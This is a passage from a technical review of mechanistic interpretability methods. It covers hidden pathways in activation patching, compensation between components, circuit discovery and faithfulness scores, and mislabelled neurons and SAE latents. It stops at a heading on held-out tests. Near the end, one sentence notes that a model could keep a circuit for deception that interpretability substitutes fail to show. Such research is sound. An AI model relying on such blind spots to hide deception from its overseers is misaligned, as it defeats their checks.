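Methods that search for a successful patch are especially likely to find hidden pathways. In the "he" and "she" task, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways visibly affected individual neurons. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural later activations reduced this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem for a version of DAS that the researchers barred from using the genuine direction.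 That version succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but don't measure how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied the range test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases after Liu and Chen excluded the direction it would normally use and the strongest component of the activations. None of those 2,232 successes failed the range test. This supports the less alarming view in the subspace dispute, since the genuine signal may extend over several directions.

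Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of its 154 successes in the "is" and "are" task depended on neurons outside their range. Even in the other models, the evidence covers only hidden pathways that the test can detect. The test caught 80 to 94% of planted cases with visible neurons, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. Pathways that keep every neuron within its range could be common in ordinary models without showing up in these results.

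### When other components compensate

A hidden pathway can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason, and compensation by other components can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose component A normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. Component B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 2 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score from 3 to 2, so A appears to contribute only 1. Removing B alone changes nothing, so B appears irrelevant. Removing both lowers the score to 0.

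All of these measurements are valid, but the first describes a network that has already adjusted to the loss of A, and researchers usually want to know what A does in the intact network. Shapley values don't show this either, because they average over the different cases. They give A a value of 2 and B a value of 1, although in the intact network A contributes 3 and B contributes 0.

A more natural replacement may not help, because B may respond to the absence of A's usual signal whether the researcher inserts zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Compensation also complicates the tests for hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen force later neurons into their usual range, components after them can adjust in turn, so the measured loss may overstate how much the original decision depended on those neurons. They give this as one reason to treat the Qwen cases only as candidates.

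In this example, a researcher could expose the compensation by recording B's output before and after removing A, or by removing both together. In a large network, however, the researcher does not know which component plays B's role, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that patching unrelated activations does neither. But when another component compensates, ablating a component that carries out the task can leave the behaviour intact, so a search that discards components with small ablation effects may discard A along with the irrelevant ones.

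## Circuit discovery: one mechanism assumed for each task

A circuit search applies patching across a whole network to find the parts that carry out a task. But people decide which prompts count as one task, and the search assumes that the network processes all of them the same way.

### How a circuit search works

The standard example is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The proposed circuit finds all the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

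Most automatic searches follow the same steps:

1. Write a set of prompts that stands for the task. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example by replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name.
2. Treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and MLP layers, and an edge is a path from one node's output to another node's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.
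3. Score every edge on every prompt. The direct way is to give the edge its value from the corrupted prompt and measure the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.
4. Average each edge's scores over all prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages, often just enough of them to reach a faithfulness score of 0.8 on held-out prompts.

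Direct scoring needs a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation. For an edge from node u to node v, it computes

score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of v)

A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, much as integrated gradients does for input features.

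To compute faithfulness, the researcher runs the network with only the circuit intact and gives all other edges their corrupted values. Let m be the average logit difference, G the full network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with every edge corrupted. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

If the full network scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the discovered circuit 2.9, the faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full network, and it can fall below 0. The value also depends on what replaces the missing edges, as with any ablation.

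Step 4 leaves one number per edge, so the search can only return one circuit. Suppose edge A adds 4 to the logit difference on some prompts, edge B adds 4 on the remaining prompts, and edge C adds 1 on all of them. The empty network scores 0, the full network scores 5, and the researcher keeps two edges:

| Prompts that use A / B | Average scores of A, B, C | Edges kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
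| 50% / 50% | 2, 2, 1 | A and B | 0.80 |
| 90% / 10% | 3.6, 0.4, 1 | A and C | 0.92 |

When the prompts are split evenly between the two routes, the circuit contains both, and its score gives no indication that no prompt uses both. When the split is uneven, the score rises to 0.92, even though the circuit recovers only a fifth of the behaviour on the prompts that use B.

### Two tasks in one circuit

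Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose in box C, and should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on held-out prompts from each task:

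| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search therefore merged two circuits instead of finding a mechanism that the tasks share.

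These percentages also show that a faithfulness score only loosely constrains which edges a circuit contains. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on addition. More than half of the edges the search selected for addition were therefore replaceable.

The pattern held for all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and it does not require an even mixture of tasks. In GPT-2, a circuit found only on sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect-object prompts, but once those prompts made up 40% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture matched the one found on indirect-object prompts alone. Scoring edges directly, without gradients, gave a similar result on the one pair of tasks where this was computationally feasible.

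Plain EAP reproduced the effect in seven of nine cases. In one exception, the circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. Checking each task separately would have exposed that circuit, but this requires knowing that the data contain two tasks.

### Variants of a single task

A model may use different mechanisms for prompts that share a task label. This is a more realistic concern than researchers accidentally mixing addition with boxes. To test for it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the vocabulary. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one of these respects.

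A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than a noise margin. They estimated the margin by repeatedly resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 percentage points. The table counts pairs of variants across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
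| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so it largely determines the totals. In one set of its variants, the prompt lists eight objects in boxes and asks about one of them. A circuit found in Qwen2.5 7B on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only questions about the first object would not have revealed that the circuit explains little of what the model does at the end of the list.

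The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may only overlap.

The circuits differ less in structure than the transfer failures suggest. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Its median was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer. Even at 0.45, two circuits of equal size share 62% of their edges, whereas two random selections of 5% of the edges would have an index of about 0.03.

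### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by mechanism first and then running an ordinary search on each group. To form the groups, they list the edges that account for 99% of each prompt's total score. They then compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.

This separated different tasks completely. It also did well on the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred. In those pairs, 100% of the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits clearly explained different variants in four of the seven pairs, and the pattern was weaker in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs.

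For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. It may therefore work mainly where the mechanisms differ most.

For variants of one task, the researchers set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many. A user may not know how many variants there are. The clusters and the circuits depend on the same approximate edge scores, so errors in the scores affect both. There is also no established way to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a user would need to do to know which circuit applies to it.

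### Templates, samples and settings

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several sentence templates. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the two other tasks examined and in another small model.

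The researchers conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unbounded. The number of templates alone doesn't establish this, since many templates can share a circuit, and here all of them fell into two groups. The practical warning is better supported. In one example, when the researchers took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

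Training models to have very few non-zero weights might force different templates for the same task to share a circuit. In such models, circuits for different templates did overlap more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a comparable amount. The extra overlap may just mean that each component performs more functions.

Circuits can also differ when the templates stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The researchers sampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, then repeated the EAP-IG search on each. In the 2025 version of their analysis, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of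 prompts. Paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with an index of 0.799, but this average covers different tasks because the subject-verb prompts were not paraphrased.

Some of the differences that Rai and colleagues found between variants could reflect unstable searches, because their noise margin covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts for the search. An index of 0.561 for repeated searches on one dataset is close to their 0.54 for variants whose circuits transfer both ways, although the models and circuit sizes differ.

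The search settings also affect which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues ran the search with seven different settings on a small Llama model that had to complete a span of years with a later year. Six of the resulting circuits had error rates of 19 or 20%, but their overlap with the median circuit, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.086 to 1. A researcher could therefore report very different circuits with equal support.

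Faster approximations add noise, but even exact scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues reduce the noise with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves on that part of the path, whereas EAP-IG weights every part equally. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for 90% of the path and then rises to 1, which raises the output by 1. If the gradient at 0 is 5, EAP-IG returns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, while CEAP returns the correct 1. Circuits from CEAP were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG when the prompts changed.

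In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe circuits from EAP and its variants more favourably, as highly stable across samples. Their software scores whole components or single neurons instead of edges, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Some apparent instability in faithfulness is harmless. If the full network changes the metric by only 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit changes it by 0.21, the faithfulness is 0.21/0.01 = 21. The same gap of 0.2 on a prompt where the full network changes the metric by 2 gives a faithfulness of 1.1. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts mostly come from such tiny denominators. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues marks a score as invalid when the denominator is close to zero, but it doesn't warn the user about merged mechanisms.

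### The same edge at every position

Many automatic searches also assume that an edge matters equally at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two resulting errors. First, positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added across positions. An edge that scores +100 at the first token and −95 at the second totals only 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 3 at each of ten tokens and totals 30, despite having much stronger effects. Second, an edge that matters at only one position can rank below an edge with small scores at many positions. For example, an edge that scores 20 at a single decisive token also ranks below the edge that totals 30.

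To see how common this is, the researchers compared edge rankings for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different subsets of the data changed 3.9%. For edges with many small effects, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Position-aware circuit discovery scores each edge separately at each position, including the paths through which attention carries information between tokens. On the task of completing a span of years, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

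Prompts of different lengths must first be aligned, because the fifth token may be a verb in one and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues align them with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. In sentences about how long an event lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply the schema. When it was also given the tokens that most affected the studied model, its schemas produced circuits about as faithful as those based on human schemas.

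The spans must come in the same order in every prompt. In the eight-box questions, a span labelled "object asked about" would break this rule because it would come first in some prompts and last in others. A schema with eight numbered objects would satisfy the rule, but averaging over all the questions could still merge the mechanisms for different positions.

### Higher faithfulness for a worse circuit

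So far, the faithfulness score has failed to show that a circuit is incomplete or mixed. It can also mislead a researcher who has to choose between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size using two measures:

- **Validation faithfulness (F)** measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
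- **Held-out behaviour (Q)** is usually the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q. The researchers ran four search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) on four tasks in pretrained language models. ACDC removes edges one by one if the output barely changes, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method, depending on what the researchers substituted for the missing edges when computing F. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher F in the misranked pairs.

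| Search method | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random guessing would misrank at most half the pairs, so F was almost useless for the choice where the error rates were highest. When the values came from another prompt, errors were less frequent and usually did little harm.

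The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues created competing circuits by editing known ones. On the task of completing a span of years, F with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. In one artificial network with a known mechanism, it scored an edited circuit above the real one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those edited circuits were on average 61 points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered context the circuit runs in. The circuit's components still receive inputs from outside the circuit, and those inputs now have unusual values. A circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside both circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals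 and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

This is good evidence that context contributes, but it doesn't show that context causes 96% of all misrankings. The researchers selected pairs whose misranking persisted on new prompts, and tried up to 50 sets of signals for each.

Some disagreements between F and Q have a simpler cause, which is that F compares probabilities while Q checks whether the answers match. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but chooses the other answer. A circuit that gives 0.90 and 0.10 has a divergence of 0.41 but chooses the same answer. The first circuit scores better on F and the second on Q, and it is debatable which circuit is better. Changing the formula for F did not remove the problem, however. With values from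 another prompt, two scores based on the margin between answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs.

Q is also an incomplete test of a mechanism. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model makes 463 errors on 42,584 indirect-object prompts. A circuit that always named the right person would match the model's answer on 98.9% of these prompts but explain none of its errors.

### One flexible mechanism or several

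Some evidence favours a single mechanism. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and gave it prompts on which its supposed algorithm should fail. In one version, the words "Mary was happy" come before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. Another version mentions Mary three times. The table gives logit differences:

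| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On prompts that repeat both "Mary" and "John", the circuit did far better than the model it was supposed to explain. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. The researchers traced the gap to the way they evaluated the circuit. Some attention heads detect repeated names, and others use this signal to suppress a name. In the full model, one of the suppressing heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". When the circuit runs alone, the evaluation replaces the paths into the duplicate-detecting heads with average values, except for those from the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppresses John,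 which happens to be correct. This effect doesn't show up on ordinary prompts, where only John is repeated.

Anyone who knows that 1 is the ideal score should notice that something is wrong with a score of 2.586. But some software can limit scores to between 0 and 1, as an optional setting in the toolkit by Seth and colleagues does, and the same result would then appear as a perfect 1. The example also shows a risk of position-specific circuits, because the right answer came from restricting the detectors to one token.

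Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. These circuits contained every attention head in the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of its edges, with additions only for the extra tokens. Most heads kept their original functions. The model therefore seems to reuse the same components, even though the three-step algorithm does not explain how it handles two repeated names.

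This is compatible with the transfer failures. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues found that six of the seven pairs of indirect-object variants transferred one way and none transferred both ways. A circuit that contains another plus a few extra edges should produce that pattern. Other work on the task also falls between the two positions. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) builds circuits from dictionary features. These largely match the known attention heads but differ subtly depending on which name comes first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) covers 15 sentence templates in both name orders and treats the circuit as specific to the prompt.

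Edge overlap alone cannot show whether a model uses the same mechanism on two variants of a task, because many edges in a circuit are replaceable and repeated searches on the same data return different circuits. A fair comparison would first measure how much circuits differ between two samples of the same variant, and count only larger differences between variants.

Interventions in the otherwise intact model would be more informative. If two variants use separate mechanisms, disabling the edges found only in one variant's circuit should impair that variant but not the other. If they share a mechanism, taking an intermediate result from one variant, such as the signal that "John" is repeated, and inserting it while the model processes a prompt of the other should have the expected effect. Finding no impairment in the first test would be weak evidence against separate mechanisms, because other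 components could compensate for the disabled edges.

Whether a task has one circuit or several may also depend on the level of description. A network might recognise a prompt's template and use a different procedure for each template, while the same heads copy the final name to the output. A researcher could reasonably call this one circuit with branches or several circuits that share a final step. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task by the model's behaviour, as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but they note that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates belong together.

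## Labels and simplified models that fit only the data they came from

A circuit search returns components and connections, but it doesn't explain what any component does. A person or a language model produces the explanation after looking at some measurements. It may be a few words about an SAE latent or a neuron (a single number in one of the network's layers), or a simplified copy of part of the network. Either way, whoever produces it assumes that the examples they inspected represent all the others.

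### How a neuron or latent gets its label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record how active the neuron or latent is at every token.
2. Pick the passages with the strongest activations, often between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Have a language model describe in a phrase what these passages share.
4. Score the label. A language model reads it and predicts the activations on a few passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

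Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens in a collection of texts. The 100 strongest activations are on the word "shall" in contracts, and the other 900 are on "shall" in novels and speeches. A labeller who sees only the top 20 will write "legal contracts", which covers a tenth of the activations. Those 20 passages also contain no information about texts outside the collection, or about contracts on which the latent was inactive.

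### One neuron, several meanings

The first clear case came from BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model. For a random selection of neurons in its last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated each neuron most strongly. The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in different datasets, although the model was the same. Questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

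Two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Sets from random directions had patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the network uses the neuron as a unit.

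Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of the activation space. Suppose each sentence's activation has two numbers, and a direction scores the sentence by adding them. Quora questions lie near (3, 0), and those about songs have the largest first number. Wikipedia sentences lie near (0, 3), and those with dates have the largest second number. The highest-scoring examples are then about songs in Quora and contain dates in Wikipedia, with similar scores in both. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains sentences that resemble each other. The annotators were also quick to see patterns, which strengthened the illusion.

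Some meanings did carry over between datasets. The frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. The second figure is small but far higher than it would be if the pattern occurred independently in each dataset.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next word are less prone to the illusion, especially when their top examples come from a varied collection of text. Even these neurons could mislead if their strongest activations occur in only one kind of text.

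### Labels as predictions of activity

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. The neurons were active on 64% of the test texts that matched their label (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the texts that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

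Huang and colleagues explain how a label that is too broad can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%, so the score almost never reflects the error. A test using texts chosen to match the label would include "2001" half the time and give a precision of 0.5.

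Among the 300 labels, the usual score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. This is weaker evidence against the score than it appears, because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation.

SAE latents can also fail to activate on text that fits their label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

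Poor generated passages do not explain the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Only 6% of the well-labelled latents had a gap this large, but the sample was favourable because the researchers had already excluded 79% of the latents they drew. Those latents activated too rarely or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew larger.

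Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate four ways in which a label can fail:

- **Clarity** measures whether texts written from the label activate the latent more than random texts do. The score is |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula to compare natural texts that express the concept with natural texts that don't.
- **Purity** measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept.
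- **Faithfulness** measures how far changing the latent's activation makes the model write about the concept.

A latent that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt" can score well on responsiveness and purity. It fails on clarity, because new sentences about belts don't activate it. The table shows average scores for two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with labels by Puri and colleagues and labels from Neuronpedia, a public database:

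| SAE size and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents, FADE | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 latents, FADE | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 latents, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes each latent harder to put into words.

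Even the description "never active" may hold only for one dataset. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia lists as dead on inputs built from the words each latent promotes or suppresses. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. However, 73% of the activated latents responded to a start marker followed by a single token, which is unlike ordinary text, so many of them may still play no role in normal use.

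### Labels as predictions of effects

Users also rely on labels to choose which latent to amplify or remove. For this, the label must describe the latent's effect on the output, which can differ from what activates it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a latent that activates on words such as "on" but mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it.

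Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the mismatch by amplifying a latent while the model wrote short texts. They then gave a language model the latent's label and three sets of texts, two of them produced by amplifying other latents, and asked it to pick the set that came from the labeled latent. For latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on top activations and 57% with labels based on the words a latent promotes, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did better still. For example, one latent was active on texts about business competition and promoted the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

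Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons by replacing the neurons' values with values from another prompt, for example to make the model convert a different number of miles. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as random neurons. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant concept changed it far more often. The labels had therefore missed neurons that mattered, though they found no task in which replacing a single neuron's value was enough to change the answer.

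### People checking automatic labels

When language models both write and score the labels, they may share the same errors. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used three experts' judgments to check 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, the experts saw passages from four bands of activation strength, labels from three language models and three scores per label. Each expert assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

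By this method, 45 to 51% of the latents had adequate labels. Another 43 to 46% were "noisy", meaning their passages had no coherent pattern for a label to describe.

These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the judgments with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over the categories. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest.

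A rule based only on automatic scores recognised 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's extensions, recognised 67 to 87% of the noisy latents. They also accepted fewer of the good labels, 55 to 75% compared with 84% for the automatic rule.

Comparing latents side by side exposed faults that could not be seen from any single label. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different latent. The experts could not test the latents on their own sentences, and one asked for that option. Some "noisy" latents may also have a clear effect on the output, which the experts would not be able to see from the passages.

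### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers can also simplify the network's computations instead of describing them in words. They drop some directions or merge similar activations, then study the simpler copy. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023; published at ICML 2024) tested whether such copies still match the original network on new kinds of input.

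The first networks were two-layer transformers that learned to balance brackets. The training data contained 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To close a bracket, the network must find the most recent one that is still open. Its first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second layer compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (a key), and takes information mainly from the position whose key matches best.

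Friedman and colleagues simplified this comparison in three ways:

- **Dimension reduction** keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys.
- **Clustering** replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the attention on the best match instead of spreading it over several positions.

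They fitted the first two on 1,000 training sequences, while the third uses no data. They then ran the network with each simplification in place:

| Test sequences | Original network | Reduced or clustered copy | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | perfect accuracy | close match; four dimensions give nearly 100% identical predictions | close match |
| New patterns | almost perfect accuracy | considerably worse match | close match |
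| Deeper nesting | about 75% accuracy | worse match; the copy with eight dimensions does poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeds | slightly more accurate than the original |

The copies fitted to data made the network look worse at generalising than it was, and the one-hot copy made it look better. A researcher who had tested only familiar patterns would not have expected either error.

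The strongest features in the queries and keys included whether the depth is odd or even. As a simplified example, suppose a copy uses only this feature and picks the latest opening bracket whose depth has the same parity as the current depth. After "( [ ]", the current depth is 1 and "(" is the only opening bracket at an odd depth, so the copy picks the right one. After "( [ { } ]", the right one is still "(", but the copy picks "{", which is more recent and also at an odd depth, 3. This copy makes no mistakes on data nested at most two deep. The real copies retained more than parity, but they also tended to pick brackets an even number of positions away from the right one.

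The second experiment used four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same among the characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It did not drop on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often reveals the type of bracket.

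The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. The most extreme case came from reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16, which gave 75% agreement on repeated words in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to copy text that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Its disagreement on a quarter of repeated words in Java was already a warning, so the four-dimensional bracket copy, which agreed almost perfectly on familiar patterns, is a better example of a silent failure.

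The result was weaker in a third experiment, on translating instructions into commands. There was no visible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

### Why the gaps occur, and later evidence

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The data used to fit the simplification may lack the relevant cases, such as deep nesting, in which case adding them should help. Or a feature may be present but vary so little in that data that the simplification drops it, even though the network uses it on harder inputs. More data of the same kind would not fix that. Neither explanation covers one-hot attention, which drops no directions and is not fitted to data. Its error arose because the original network spread its attention too widely on deeply nested inputs, and the simplification removed that fault.

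Later work supports parts of this account, mostly indirectly. The probe results of Yoo and Skapars and of *Pretty Linear Liars* conflict on whether low-variance directions matter, so variance alone can't show whether a direction matters. The indirect-object circuit that outperformed GPT-2 small resembles the one-hot result because in both cases a simplification removed a weakness of the original.

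Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps they measured may differ in size in large models. In 2026, Barez and colleagues raised the same problem for SAEs and other learned substitutes for a model's computations, which may reproduce the model's behaviour through different mechanisms. The original model may therefore have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the substitute.

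### Held-out tests

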